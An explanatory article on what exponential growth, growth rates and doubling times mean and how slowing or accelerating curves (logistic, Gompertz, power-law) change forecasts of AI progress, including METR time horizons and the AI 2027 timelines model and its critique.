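# Can exponential AI progress slow down and still be exponential? Growth rates, doubling times and forecasts

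## What do "exponential", "growth rate" and "doubling time" mean?

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period of time. Savings at a fixed rate of compound interest grow this way, and so does a colony of bacteria while its food lasts. Many people also describe progress in artificial intelligence as exponential, and some add that it is slowing, but people who agree on both points can still expect very different futures. One person may expect AI systems to level off near a ceiling, while another expects some measure of their ability to keep doubling, but every six months instead of every four. Even without a ceiling, that slowdown makes a large difference. Over three years, a quantity multiplies by 512 if it doubles every four months and by 64 if it doubles every six.

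Much of the argument is about one chart from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. *How do you measure an AI boom?* (The Indian Express, 2026) described researchers and investors studying the chart for signs that the boom is tapering off or accelerating, or for confirmation of what they already believed. The rate matters to anyone trying to predict a date because, as the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can make dramatic differences to when things happen.

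### Equivalent forms of exponential growth

Write x(t) for the size of a quantity at time t, and x₀ for its size at the start. The quantity grows exponentially if

x(t) = x₀ · e^(gt)

where e is about 2.718 and g is a positive constant. This constant is the relative growth rate: the rate of change of the quantity divided by its current size. A city of a million people that is adding 20,000 a year has a relative growth rate of 0.02 per year. So does a village of 500 that is adding ten.

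The formula has consequences that serve equally well as definitions. Divide the size at time t + s by the size at time t. Both x₀ and t cancel, which leaves e^(gs), so the growth factor depends only on the length of the interval and never on when it begins. Now ask how long an interval must be for the factor to equal 2. Solving e^(gd) = 2 gives the doubling time,

d = ln 2 / g

where ln 2, the natural logarithm of 2, is about 0.693. Since g is constant, d is constant as well, and the tenth doubling takes exactly as long as the first. Finally, take the logarithm of both sides of the original formula. The result is ln x = ln x₀ + gt, the equation of a straight line with slope g.

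Exponential growth doesn't have to be fast. An economy that grows by 2% a year doubles in about 35 years, and it is growing just as exponentially as something that doubles every four months. In everyday speech, "exponential" often just means "very fast", which causes a lot of confusion.

Real quantities rarely keep g perfectly constant. When g changes, ln 2 / g still gives a doubling time for each moment, but like a speedometer reading, it describes only the current rate. A car doing 60 miles an hour will cover 60 miles in the next hour only if it holds that speed. Similarly, a quantity with a current doubling time of four months will double in four months only if g stays the same.

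### Converting between the forms

The same growth can be stated as a doubling time, a yearly factor or a percentage, and writers on AI switch freely between them. If a quantity doubles every four months, it doubles three times a year and so grows by a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Its relative growth rate is 3 × ln 2, or about 2.08 per year. The base-2 logarithm of the yearly factor gives the number of doublings per year, so a factor of 8 means 3 doublings, and dividing 12 months by 3 gives the doubling time of four months.

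| Doubling time | Doublings per year | Growth factor per year | Relative growth rate g, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1 | 2 | 0.69 |
| 7 months | 1.71 | 3.3 | 1.19 |
| 6 months | 2 | 4 | 1.39 |
| 4 months | 3 | 8 | 2.08 |
| 3 months | 4 | 16 | 2.77 |

A percentage can describe the same growth in two ways. A quantity that multiplies by 8 in a year ends the year 700% larger, but its relative growth rate is 208% per year. The 208% is the rate at a single instant. The year-end figure is higher because the amount added increases as the quantity grows. The common shortcut of dividing 70 by the percentage to find the doubling time works with the instantaneous rate (70/208 is about a third of a year, or four months). With the year-end figure, it gives a tenth of a year, or about five weeks, which is far too short. The two percentages are nearly equal at 2% a year, but far apart at the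 rates people quote for AI.

"Twice as fast" needs similar care. If it means that the relative growth rate has doubled, then the doubling time has halved and the yearly factor has been squared, from 8 to 64 in the example. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) looked at the length of software task that AI systems can manage. He put its doubling time at around 135 days in 2025, compared with about 210 days historically, and called this progress perhaps 50% faster. The 50% refers to the relative growth rate, since 210/135 is 1.56. The same change shortened the doubling time by 36% and nearly doubled the yearly factor, from about 3.3 to about 6.5.

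### Logarithmic scales

On an ordinary chart, equal distances up the vertical axis represent equal amounts, but on a logarithmic scale they represent equal ratios. The step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100, and a doubling takes up the same height wherever it occurs. An exponential therefore becomes a straight line, and a steeper line means a higher relative growth rate. If the axis is marked in powers of 2, the slope is the number of doublings per year.

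On an ordinary chart, an exponential curve seems to lie flat for a long time and then shoot upwards, even though its growth rate is constant. The position of the bend depends on the range of the chart. If the same curve is drawn over a longer period, with the vertical axis rescaled to fit, the bend appears at a later date. On a logarithmic chart, constant exponential growth is a straight line, so a real change in the growth rate appears as a change in slope.

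*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that METR's chart has a logarithmic vertical scale, so a straight line already means exponential progress, and a new model well above the old line suggests even faster progress. Lee also warns that a single point above the line may be a measurement error. A line that begins to flatten on a logarithmic chart is easy to misread as a sign that yearly gains are shrinking, when they may still be growing.

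### What "slowing" can refer to

Someone who says that something is slowing may mean its absolute gain per year, its relative growth rate, or its level compared with an earlier forecast. It can be slowing by one of these measures but not by another. For example, an invented quantity might start at 1 and reach 3, 8, 18 and 36 over the next four years, while one forecast from year 0 had it doubling every year and another had it tripling.

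| Year | Size | Gain during the year | Factor for the year | Average g | Forecast: doubling | Forecast: tripling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | | | | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3.00 | 1.10 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 | 2.67 | 0.98 | 4 | 9 |
| 3 | 18 | 10 | 2.25 | 0.81 | 8 | 27 |
| 4 | 36 | 18 | 2.00 | 0.69 | 16 | 81 |

The absolute gain rises every year, from 2 to 18, while the relative growth rate falls every year, from tripling in the first year to doubling in the fourth. At the end, the quantity is more than twice as large as someone who forecast yearly doubling would have expected, but less than half as large as someone who forecast yearly tripling would have expected. An observer could therefore accurately report that the quantity is speeding up or slowing down, depending on the measure, and that it is ahead of forecast or behind, depending on the forecast.

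The gain at any moment equals g times the current size, so the gain can rise while g, the relative growth rate, falls. This happens when the size grows by a larger factor than g shrinks. People who watch totals (new users, dollars spent, chips installed) can therefore feel that things are moving faster than ever, even as the line on a logarithmic chart bends downward.

If the absolute gain is falling, growth is not exponential, because in exponential growth the gain rises along with the quantity. Growth is also not strictly exponential while its relative rate is falling. However, the rate may drop from one steady value to another, and growth is then exponential both before and after the drop. For example, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, once summarised growth in the computing used to train leading models as slowing to a factor of 4.2 a year after 2018, which is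 still a doubling about every 5.8 months. If the rate keeps falling, the quantity may grow without limit or approach a ceiling, depending on how the rate falls.

Growth can fall short of a forecast and still be exponential, or even be getting faster. Greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant AI systems completing eight-hour tasks half of the time by August. OpenAI released GPT-5 that month, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists its time horizon at the same success rate as around 2 hours and 17 minutes. Progress was faster than its historical rate but well short of the very fast scenario.

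The writer Ramez Naam uses "slower" in this forecaster's sense in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). Naam accepts that METR's chart shows an exponential, but argues that the tasks AI systems complete in real work inside AI companies are far shorter than influential forecasts imply, in one case by a factor of more than 100. On an exponential, a gap of a factor of 100 amounts to a delay of just under 7 doublings, or a little over two years at four months per doubling. Naam also says the gap is widening, which is a stronger claim because it means the actual length of tasks has a lower relative growth rate than the forecast. The actual growth rate may still be higher than it was a year earlier.

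### Three measures of AI progress

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It measures what developers put into a system, not how capable the system is. It also differs from the cost and duration of training, since a cheaper chip can perform the same operations for less money and a faster one can perform them sooner. For the largest models the count has more than 25 digits, and charts of it almost always use a logarithmic scale. Zero means no computation, so it makes sense to say that one model used twice as much compute as another.

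The time horizon measures an AI system's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete with a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A task's length is the time human experts take to do it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, most of them in software. Picking out which of four files is a shell script takes a person three seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, with only examples to show the rules, takes about an hour. Speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by rewriting its core for graphics chips takes eight hours. A two-hour horizon refers to human working time, and METR reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times,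 not as a thousand-hour task. The human times come from skilled people new to the project, so they are closer to those of a freelancer on the first day than to those of someone who knows the code. METR revised the measure in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the revision added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take humans far longer.

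A capability index is a single score fitted to a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests. A single benchmark is of little use for comparing models over a long period, because early models score close to zero and later ones close to full marks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes a way around this. When the same models are tested on several benchmarks, their results show which benchmarks are harder, and a chain of such overlaps puts old and new models on one scale. Epoch AI uses this method to compute the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from 41 benchmarks. Anthropic has its own version for its models, the AECI (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, 2026). The ECI has no maximum, and Epoch AI chose its units for convenience, so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5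 scores 150. A rise of ten points is meant to represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale, but the zero is arbitrary, as it is for temperature in degrees Celsius. Calling GPT-5 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet therefore makes no more sense than calling 20°C twice as hot as 10°C.

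## Is a curve that grows ever more slowly still exponential?

A curve that grows ever more slowly is not strictly exponential, because exponential growth has a constant relative rate. *A General Description of Growth Trends* (2022) calls growth "decelerated" if its relative rate falls as the quantity grows.

Still, someone who talks about a slowing exponential usually has a sensible curve in mind. It could be any of these four:

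- The growth rate drops and then holds steady at a lower value.
- The rate keeps falling, but towards a floor above zero. Growth gets closer and closer to an exponential at the floor rate.
- The rate falls towards zero, but slowly enough that the quantity still grows without limit. Power laws such as t² behave like this, and so do "stretched exponentials" such as e^√t.
- The rate falls towards zero so quickly that the quantity never passes a ceiling. The S-shaped logistic and Gompertz curves belong here.

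All four lose steepness on a logarithmic chart, and for a while they can look much the same.

### Which slowing curves have a ceiling?

Since g is the slope of ln x, adding it up from time 0 to time T gives the total rise in ln x, and

x(T) = x₀ · exp(∫₀ᵀ g dt)

The integral is the area under a graph of g against time. If growth is measured in doublings per year, this area is the number of doublings completed by time T. The quantity has a ceiling if and only if that number stays below some fixed limit, however large T gets.

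A quantity can grow without limit even if its growth rate falls toward zero. If the rate after t years is 3/(1+t) doublings a year, it falls from 3 to 1.5 after one year and to 1 after two. The number of doublings completed by year T is 3 ln(1+T), which eventually passes any number. If the rate is instead 3/(1+t)² doublings a year, the total is 3T/(1+T), which is always less than 3, so the quantity never reaches 8 times its starting size. In general, if the rate falls in proportion to 1/t^q, there is a ceiling when q is greater than 1 and none when q is 1 or less.

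A simpler test for sub-exponential growth is whether g tends to zero. If it does, g eventually falls below the rate of any exponential, however slow, and stays there, so the exponential eventually overtakes the curve. Logistic and Gompertz curves also pass this test, but unlike a power law, they have a finite area under the graph of g.

The table applies these tests to a quantity that starts at size 1 and is initially doubling three times a year.

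| Doublings per year after t years | Size after 3 years | Size after 10 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 512 | 1.07 billion | Exponential |
| 3 for one year, then 2 | 128 | 2.1 million | Exponential after the break |
| 1 + 2·2^(−t) | 46 | 7,550 | Approaches yearly doubling |
| 3/√(1+t) | 64 | 15,300 | Unlimited but sub-exponential |
| 3/(1+t) | 18 | 146 | Unlimited but sub-exponential |
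| 3·2^(−t) | 14 | 20 | Ceiling near 20.1 |

A growth rate of 1 + 2·2^(−t) doublings a year, with t in years, starts at three and falls toward one. The excess over one doubling a year halves every year, so it adds only 2/ln 2, or about 2.89, doublings in total, which is a factor of about 7.4. After a few years, the curve is therefore almost identical to one that doubles every year but started 7.4 times higher. If the rate instead starts at three doublings a year and halves every year toward zero, it provides only 3/ln 2, or about 4.33, doublings in total, so the curve stays below e³, or about 20.1, times its starting value.

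The stretched exponential, which grows at 3/√(1+t) doublings a year, is twice as large after ten years as the curve with a floor. The curve with a floor overtakes it for good after about fifteen and a half years. The word "eventually" in the definition of sub-exponential growth can therefore mean a long time.

A forecaster would also find it hard to tell the rates 3/(1+t) and 3·2^(−t) apart early on. After one year both equal 1.5 doublings a year, and the second curve, which has a ceiling, is slightly ahead, at 4.5 times its starting value against 4.2. After ten years the curve without a ceiling is more than seven times larger than the other, and the gap keeps widening. These rates are invented, and real AI progress may not be slowing. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of four capability measures.

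### When do absolute gains keep rising?

The gain per unit of time is x′ = gx, where the prime denotes a rate of change. Differentiating once more shows whether that gain is itself growing:

x″ = g′x + gx′ = x(g² + g′)

When growth is slowing in relative terms, g′ is negative, and gains keep rising as long as g² outweighs it.

The condition is easier to use when written in terms of the doubling time, d = ln 2/g. Its derivative is d′ = −ln 2 · g′/g², so x″ is positive exactly when d′ is less than ln 2, or about 0.69. Absolute gains therefore keep rising as long as the doubling time lengthens by less than about 0.69 months per month. If it lengthens by exactly ln 2 months per month, the quantity grows in a straight line.

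The growth rate can therefore fall a lot while the gains keep rising. A doubling time that goes from four months to six over a year lengthens by only 0.17 months per month. For the gains to stop rising, it would have to go from four months to more than twelve in a year.

If a quantity grows at 3/(1+t) doublings a year, with t in years, its doubling time lengthens by a third of a month per month, so its gains rise forever even though its growth rate falls toward zero. If it grows at 3·2^(−t) doublings a year instead, the gains rise only for the first 19 months, from 2.1 to 5.1 times the starting value per year. By then the growth rate has fallen by two thirds, to one doubling a year, and the curve reaches its inflection point at 7.4 times the starting value.

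Falling gains don't imply a ceiling either. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) tabulates curves by how their gain depends on their size. One of them, x′ = e^(−x), grows like the logarithm of time. Its gains shrink from the start, yet it eventually passes every level. If it starts at zero and time is measured in years, it takes about 485 million years to reach 20.

### Logistic and Gompertz curves

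A logistic curve follows the equation

x′ = ax(1 − x/K)

where K is the ceiling. Ord describes it as exponential growth with an extra damping term. Multiplied out, the equation is x′ = ax − ax²/K, and while x is small compared with K, the subtracted part hardly matters.

Dividing the logistic equation by x gives the relative growth rate, a(1 − x/K), which falls from the start. It is 99% of a when the quantity has reached 1% of its ceiling, and 90% when it has reached 10%. The absolute gain per year is largest at x = K/2, halfway to the ceiling, where the relative rate has already fallen to a/2. Someone who waits for the yearly gains to shrink before concluding that growth is slowing will therefore notice only after the relative rate has halved.

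The relative growth rate of a Gompertz curve depends on time. It falls by the same percentage every year, g = g₀e^(−bt), so the curve approaches a ceiling of x₀·e^(g₀/b). The rate that halves every year in the table is an example. Benjamin Gompertz devised the formula in 1825 to describe how human death rates rise with age, and insurers soon adopted it. *The use of Gompertz models in growth analyses, and new Gompertz-model approach* (Tjørve and Tjørve, 2017) describes how biologists later applied it to animals ranging from cattle to razor clams. The curve's inflection point always comes at 1/e (36.8%) of the ceiling, earlier than the logistic's 50%.

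A logistic curve and a Gompertz curve can start at the same size and speed and approach the same ceiling, yet differ a lot along the way. If both start at 1, initially grow at 3 doublings a year and have a ceiling of 20.1, like the Gompertz curve in the table, then after one year the logistic has reached 6.4 and the Gompertz 4.5, compared with 8 for a true exponential. After three years the logistic is at 19.6 and has almost stopped growing, while the Gompertz is at 13.8 with nearly a third of its climb left. The logistic looks exponential for longer, then levels off more abruptly.

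People have already argued about whether to call AI progress exponential. Ethan Mollick, a professor of management at the Wharton School, repeatedly described it that way, but added in one social media post that it was technically logistic. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* argues that this correction matters a great deal, because an exponential implies absolute improvement that speeds up without end, while a logistic implies slower improvement and then a plateau. The objection holds for the long run, but for the next few years it depends on where AI is on the curve. A logistic quantity that has covered less than half the distance to its ceiling still has its largest yearly gains to come. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, accepts that every real exponential eventually flattens into an S-shape, but points out that knowing this doesn't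 tell anyone when the flattening will happen.

Data on tumours show how hard it can be to tell whether a slowing curve has a ceiling. A tumour's relative growth rate tends to fall over time. In *Classical Mathematical Models for Description and Prediction of Experimental Tumor Growth*, Benzekry, Lamont and colleagues (2014) measured lung tumours in 20 mice and human breast tumours in another 34, and fitted a range of growth equations to each animal's data. The Gompertz curve, which has a ceiling, was one of the two best fits for both kinds of tumour. The other was a power law for the lung tumours and, for the breast tumours, a curve that grows exponentially at first and then in a straight line. Both of these grow forever. None of the equations could reliably forecast the lung tumours beyond the next day's measurement.

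### Power laws and the equation x′ = k·x^r

Exponential growth satisfies x′ = kx. A small change to the equation produces a whole family of slower curves:

x′ = k·x^r, with r below 1

The relative growth rate is now k·x^(r−1), which shrinks as x grows. (With r above 1 it would rise instead, and growth would be faster than exponential.) Moving all the x terms to one side and integrating gives

x(t) = (x₀^(1−r) + (1−r)kt)^(1/(1−r))

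After a long time, x therefore grows like t raised to the power 1/(1−r). This is a straight line when r = 0, t² when r = ½, and t¹⁰ when r = 0.9. Ord's table goes up to r = 0.999, which gives t¹⁰⁰⁰. All of these curves grow without limit, and even the last is sub-exponential, though it would be hard to tell from an exponential for a very long time.

Each time x doubles, its relative growth rate falls by a factor of 2^(1−r). With r = ½, each doubling takes about 41% longer than the one before. The current doubling time lengthens at a constant rate of (1−r) ln 2 months per month. Absolute gains rise if this rate is below the limit of 0.69 (r is positive), stay constant if it equals the limit (r is zero), and fall if it is above the limit (r is negative). The table's rate of 3/(1+t) doublings a year belongs to this family, with r at about 0.52.

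Tumour growth shows what r can mean physically. If every cell in a tumour divides at a steady pace, growth is proportional to volume, so r = 1 and the tumour grows exponentially. If only the cells near the surface divide, growth is proportional to surface area, and therefore to volume to the power ⅔. Then r = ⅔, the radius grows at a constant rate and the volume grows like t³. Benzekry and colleagues note that researchers have observed this constant radial growth in gliomas, a type of brain tumour.

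In standard economic models of growth driven by research, progress often depends on a growing number of researchers, so the growth rate approaches zero once the population stops growing. The economist Alwyn Young described such a case as development grinding to a halt. In *When economic growth is less than exponential*, Groth, Koch and Steger (2009) objected that economists were treating everything short of exponential growth as stagnation, even though output per person can rise without limit while its growth rate approaches zero. They proposed the name "regular growth" for curves on which the growth rate's percentage rate of decline is proportional to the growth rate, so that when one halves, the other does too. Their "damping coefficient" equals 1 − r, so it is 0 for exponential growth and 1 for a straight line.

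Groth and colleagues also fitted the formula to income per person in a sample of rich countries since the Second World War. The damping coefficient was 0.17 for the United Kingdom, where growth started at 2.3% a year in 1951, and 1.43 for Germany, where it started at 12.4%. By the formula, fifty years of such growth would lower the British rate to about 1.9% and the German rate to 1.3%. Germany's coefficient is above 1, so even its absolute gains were shrinking, although a curve of this kind never levels off. They called the fit remarkable but didn't claim to have shown that growth was heading for zero. The same figures might describe countries that were settling into steady exponential growth at a lower rate.

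### How epidemiologists measure sub-exponential growth

Standard models of epidemics assume that cases grow exponentially at first. Viboud, Simonsen and Chowell (2015) tested that assumption in *A generalized-growth model to characterize the early ascending phase of infectious disease outbreaks* by applying the equation x′ = k·x^r to the total number of cases so far. They named this the generalized-growth model. They write the exponent as p and call it the deceleration parameter, although a lower p means more deceleration. With p = 1, the outbreak grows exponentially. With p = ½, the number of new cases per week rises linearly, and with p = 0 it stays constant.

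For each outbreak, they used data from roughly the first three to five disease generations, a generation being the typical time between one infection and the infections it causes. They fitted k and p together to the curve of new cases, then simulated 200 noisy versions of the best-fitting curve to see how much the estimates varied. They also tested whether the extra parameter improved on a plain exponential enough to justify including it.

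| Outbreak | Estimated p | Total cases grow roughly like |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza, San Francisco, 1918 | 0.98 | t^50 |
| Smallpox, Khulna (Bangladesh), 1972 | 0.95 | t^20 |
| Plague, Bombay, 1905 | 0.85 | t^6.7 |
| HIV/AIDS, New York City, 1982–2002 | 0.57 | t^2.3 |
| Measles, London, 1948 | 0.5 | t² |
| Foot-and-mouth disease, Uruguay, 2001 | 0.4 | t^1.7 |
| Ebola, Bomi (Liberia), 2014 | 0.14 | t^1.2 |

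The average p across all the outbreaks was 0.61. Only a few came near 1, and an epidemiologist who assumed exponential growth would have badly overestimated most of the others. The individual estimates are rough, however. In Guéckédou, the district of Guinea where the West African Ebola epidemic probably began, the best estimate of p was 0.71, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.31 to 1.0, so growth there could have been exponential or much slower.

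Viboud and colleagues suggest that the pattern depends on who meets whom. Influenza travels through the air and can reach many strangers, but Ebola needs close contact, so an infected person mostly exposes a small circle of people, and soon few of them are left to infect. Changes in behaviour and public health measures can have the same effect. The West African Ebola epidemic as a whole looked exponential at first, even though each local outbreak was sub-exponential, because the national totals combined outbreaks that started at different times.

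Epidemiologists still use the model. *Data-driven estimation of the instantaneous reproduction number and growth rates* applied it to the 2022 mpox outbreaks in seven European countries and found sub-exponential growth in all of them, mostly with p below 0.5. *GrowthPredict*, a software toolbox with a tutorial, offers the model as a standard option for fitting and forecasting.

### How much does the loose usage matter?

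People who call a slowing curve exponential often mean "exponential for now", which is easier to defend than the everyday sense of "very fast". Any smoothly growing curve is nearly exponential over a short enough period, because its relative growth rate changes little in that time. If a quantity grows at 3/(1+t) doublings a year, where t is in years, its growth rate falls quickly. Even so, an exponential with the same starting value and growth rate is less than 1% too high after a month, about 6% too high after three months, and too high by a factor of almost 2 after a year.

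This defence works for other shapes as well. John Lienhard of the University of Houston observes that every exponential looks like a straight line at first. A period short enough to make any curve look exponential may also be short enough to make it look linear, in which case calling it exponential adds nothing. The term is informative when the growth rate has held roughly steady over several doublings, so it makes sense to measure "short enough" in doublings rather than months. For a curve that follows x′ = k·x^r, an exponential with the same initial rate stays within about 10% of it for one doubling if r = ½, and for just over three doublings if r = 0.96.

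Epidemiologists have also studied how an approximation that fits the data well can forecast poorly. Chowell and Viboud (2016), in *Is it growing exponentially fast?*, simulated 500 outbreaks with p at 0.96, so growth was slightly slower than exponential. Each outbreak began with one case and had a growth constant of 0.4 per day and a generation of five days. They fitted an exponential to the first three generations and used it to forecast the next three. The forecasts diverged from the simulated outbreaks within a few generations. Fitting to more data didn't help, because the estimate of the growth constant became more biased as the fitting period grew from three generations to five.

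Leaving out the random noise shows roughly how large the error is. Under the same equation, total cases reach about 216 on day 15 and 18,000 on day 30. An exponential that also starts at one case and passes through 216 on day 15 stays within 16% of the true curve over those 15 days, and most real case counts would be further off than that. By day 30, it predicts 47,000 cases, which is 2.6 times too many.

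## Why do a changing growth rate and a changing doubling time give different forecasts?

When growth is exactly exponential, extending the growth rate gives the same forecast as extending the doubling time. Once the rate changes, a forecaster has to choose which of the two to extend, usually by drawing a straight line through the recent figures. But the doubling time is the reciprocal of the number of doublings per year, and the reciprocal of a sloping straight line is a curve. Two people can therefore start from the same measurements and reach very different forecasts if one extends the growth rate in a straight line and the other does the same with the doubling time.

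Driving speeds work the same way. A driver who slows from 60 miles an hour to 30 goes from one minute per mile to two. The midpoint between the two speeds is 45 miles an hour, but the midpoint between the two times is a minute and a half per mile, which is 40 miles an hour.

### When growth slows down

Suppose a quantity's doubling time goes from four months to eight over three years, so that its growth rate falls from 3 doublings a year to 1.5. If the growth rate falls in a straight line, it averages 2.25 doublings a year. Over three years, that makes 6.75 doublings, or 108-fold growth.

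If the doubling time rose in a straight line instead, it was 4 + 4t/3 months after t years. The growth rate was then 12 divided by that, or 9/(3+t) doublings a year, and the number of doublings was

∫₀³ 9/(3+t) dt = 9 ln 2 ≈ 6.24

which makes the quantity about 75 times larger. So the two assumptions disagree by more than 40% about the three years that have already passed. A measurement of the quantity's size at the end would show which was closer. Someone who knows only the two doubling times can't tell.

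The forecasts differ more if both lines continue.

| Year | Size if the doubling time rises linearly | Size if the growth rate falls linearly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 75 | 108 |
| 6 | 950 | 512 |
| 9 | 5,700 | 108 |
| 12 | 23,000 | 1 |

If the doubling time rises linearly, the quantity follows a power law with an exponent of 6.24 and grows forever. If the growth rate falls linearly instead, the quantity peaks in year 6, when the rate reaches zero, and then shrinks along a bell curve. A population could shrink this way, but the longest time horizon any AI system has reached so far is a record and can't fall, so its growth rate has to stop falling linearly before year 6.

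The linear growth rate gives more growth up to year 3, but the linear doubling time gives more by year 6. When the doubling time changes linearly, the growth rate follows a reciprocal curve. Between any two of its points, this curve is below the straight line that joins them, and outside those points it is above the line. After the last measurement, a linear trend in doubling times therefore always implies a higher growth rate than a linear trend in growth rates, whether growth is slowing down or speeding up.

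### When growth speeds up

Now suppose the doubling time falls from seven months to four over three years. If it keeps falling linearly, by one month a year, it will reach zero four years after the last measurement. Infinitely many doublings would fit into those four years, so the formula has a finite-time singularity.

The same two measurements give a growth rate of 1.71 doublings a year at first and 3 at the end. If the rate keeps rising in a straight line, it reaches 4.71 doublings a year after another four years. It averages 3.86 over those years, which gives about 15.4 more doublings, or growth by a factor of about 44,000. The forecast stays finite at that date and after it.

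| Years after the last measurement | Further growth, doubling time falling linearly | Further growth, growth rate rising linearly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11-fold | 9-fold |
| 2 | 320-fold | 116-fold |
| 3 | 102,000-fold | 1,950-fold |
| 4 | Infinite | 44,000-fold |

After one year the forecasts are less than 20% apart, which is well within the error of most measurements of AI capability. After three years they differ by a factor of more than 50.

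On both of these super-exponential curves, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Only one has a singularity, because a singularity requires the doubling times to shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. When the growth rate rises in a straight line, that sum has no limit. The number of doublings eventually grows like the square of the time, so a hundred times as many doublings take about ten times as long.

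A forecaster can avoid choosing between the two descriptions by assuming that the rate changes by the same percentage every year. A doubling time that rises by 26% a year gives the same curve as a growth rate that falls by 21% a year. In the slowing example, this curve grows 90-fold in three years and about 850-fold in six. It is a Gompertz curve, with a ceiling at about 8,100 times the starting size. In the speeding example, the same assumption gives about 18 more doublings in four years and no singularity. The assumption favors neither description, but it still determines whether growth has a ceiling.

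### Change per doubling and change per year

"Doubling times are getting 10% longer" is ambiguous, because it could mean 10% per doubling or 10% per year.

Suppose the first doubling takes a time T, and each later one takes 10% longer than the last. The first n doublings then take

T(1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1ⁿ⁻¹) = 10T(1.1ⁿ − 1)

Setting this equal to t and solving for n gives n = ln(1 + t/10T)/ln 1.1. The size is 2ⁿ times the starting size, so

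x(t) = x₀ · (1 + t/10T)^(ln 2/ln 1.1)

This is a power law with an exponent of about 7.27, so it has no ceiling. Each doubling takes 10% longer than the one before, so the doubling time rises in a straight line, by a tenth of a month per month.

If the doubling time rises by 10% per year instead, starting from four months, the result is another Gompertz curve, which levels off after 3/ln 1.1, or about 31.5, doublings, a factor of roughly 3 billion. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% longer than the last, growth has no ceiling. But it is much slower at first, because the doubling time rises by 10% nearly three times in the first year rather than once. After ten years, the Gompertz curve has grown about 660,000-fold and the curve without a ceiling 24,000-fold. The second curve takes about 63 years to catch up.

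When each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the sum becomes

T(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 10T(1 − 0.9ⁿ)

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total time for infinitely many doublings is only 10T, ten times as long as the first one takes. The size at time t is x₀ · (1 − t/10T)^(−6.58), which becomes infinite at t = 10T. In general, if each doubling takes a fraction α less time than the last, the size becomes infinite at t = T/α. Raising α from 10% to 20% halves that time, from 10T to 5T.

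### The shrinking doublings in AI 2027

One well-known AI forecast used this formula. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), part of the research behind the scenario, estimated when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply.

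In their simpler method, Lifland and Jurkovic extrapolated METR's time horizon at 80% success, which stood at 15 minutes. Their central estimate of the current doubling time was 4.5 months, and they considered three ways it could change. Lifland gave a 45% chance that it would stay constant, a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% more. Jurkovic's probabilities were 50%, 40% and 10%. They disagreed more about the time horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's central estimate was a month and a half of human working time, and Lifland's was ten years.

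Applied to those central estimates, and before any of the model's other adjustments, the rules give these waiting times.

| Horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Each takes 10% less time | Constant | Each takes 10% more time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10 | 29 months | 45 months | 71 months |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 37 months | 73 months | 168 months |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times higher than Jurkovic's. Reaching it takes eight months longer if doubling times shrink, but eight years longer if they lengthen. For someone confident that doubling times are shrinking, how capable a superhuman coder must be therefore makes little difference to the forecast. At a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, ten doublings take 45 months, and the forecast with shrinking doubling times reaches infinity in the same period.

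Lifland and Jurkovic gave two arguments for expecting each doubling to take less time than the last. METR's data showed a doubling time of about 3.5 months from 2024 onward, though from few data points, compared with seven months since 2019. They also thought that, for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks is a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day tasks. Under the 10% rule, the later step takes roughly 40% less time than the earlier one.

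The "constant" case wasn't exponential in calendar time either. In all three cases of the model, AI also sped up AI research, so a month of work eventually produced as much progress as several months at the 2024 pace. The 10% rule applied to this progress, so the calendar dates came sooner than those in the table.

### The published objections

The most detailed criticism came from a computational physicist who blogs as titotal. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) derived the singularity at T/α, which doesn't depend on the starting horizon. Even if the starting horizon were a nanosecond and the required horizon a trillion years, this curve would still reach the threshold before the end of 2029. A Reddit user had lowered the starting horizon in the full simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The median arrival date for a superhuman coder moved to 2035,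 but the most likely date was still the middle of 2026.

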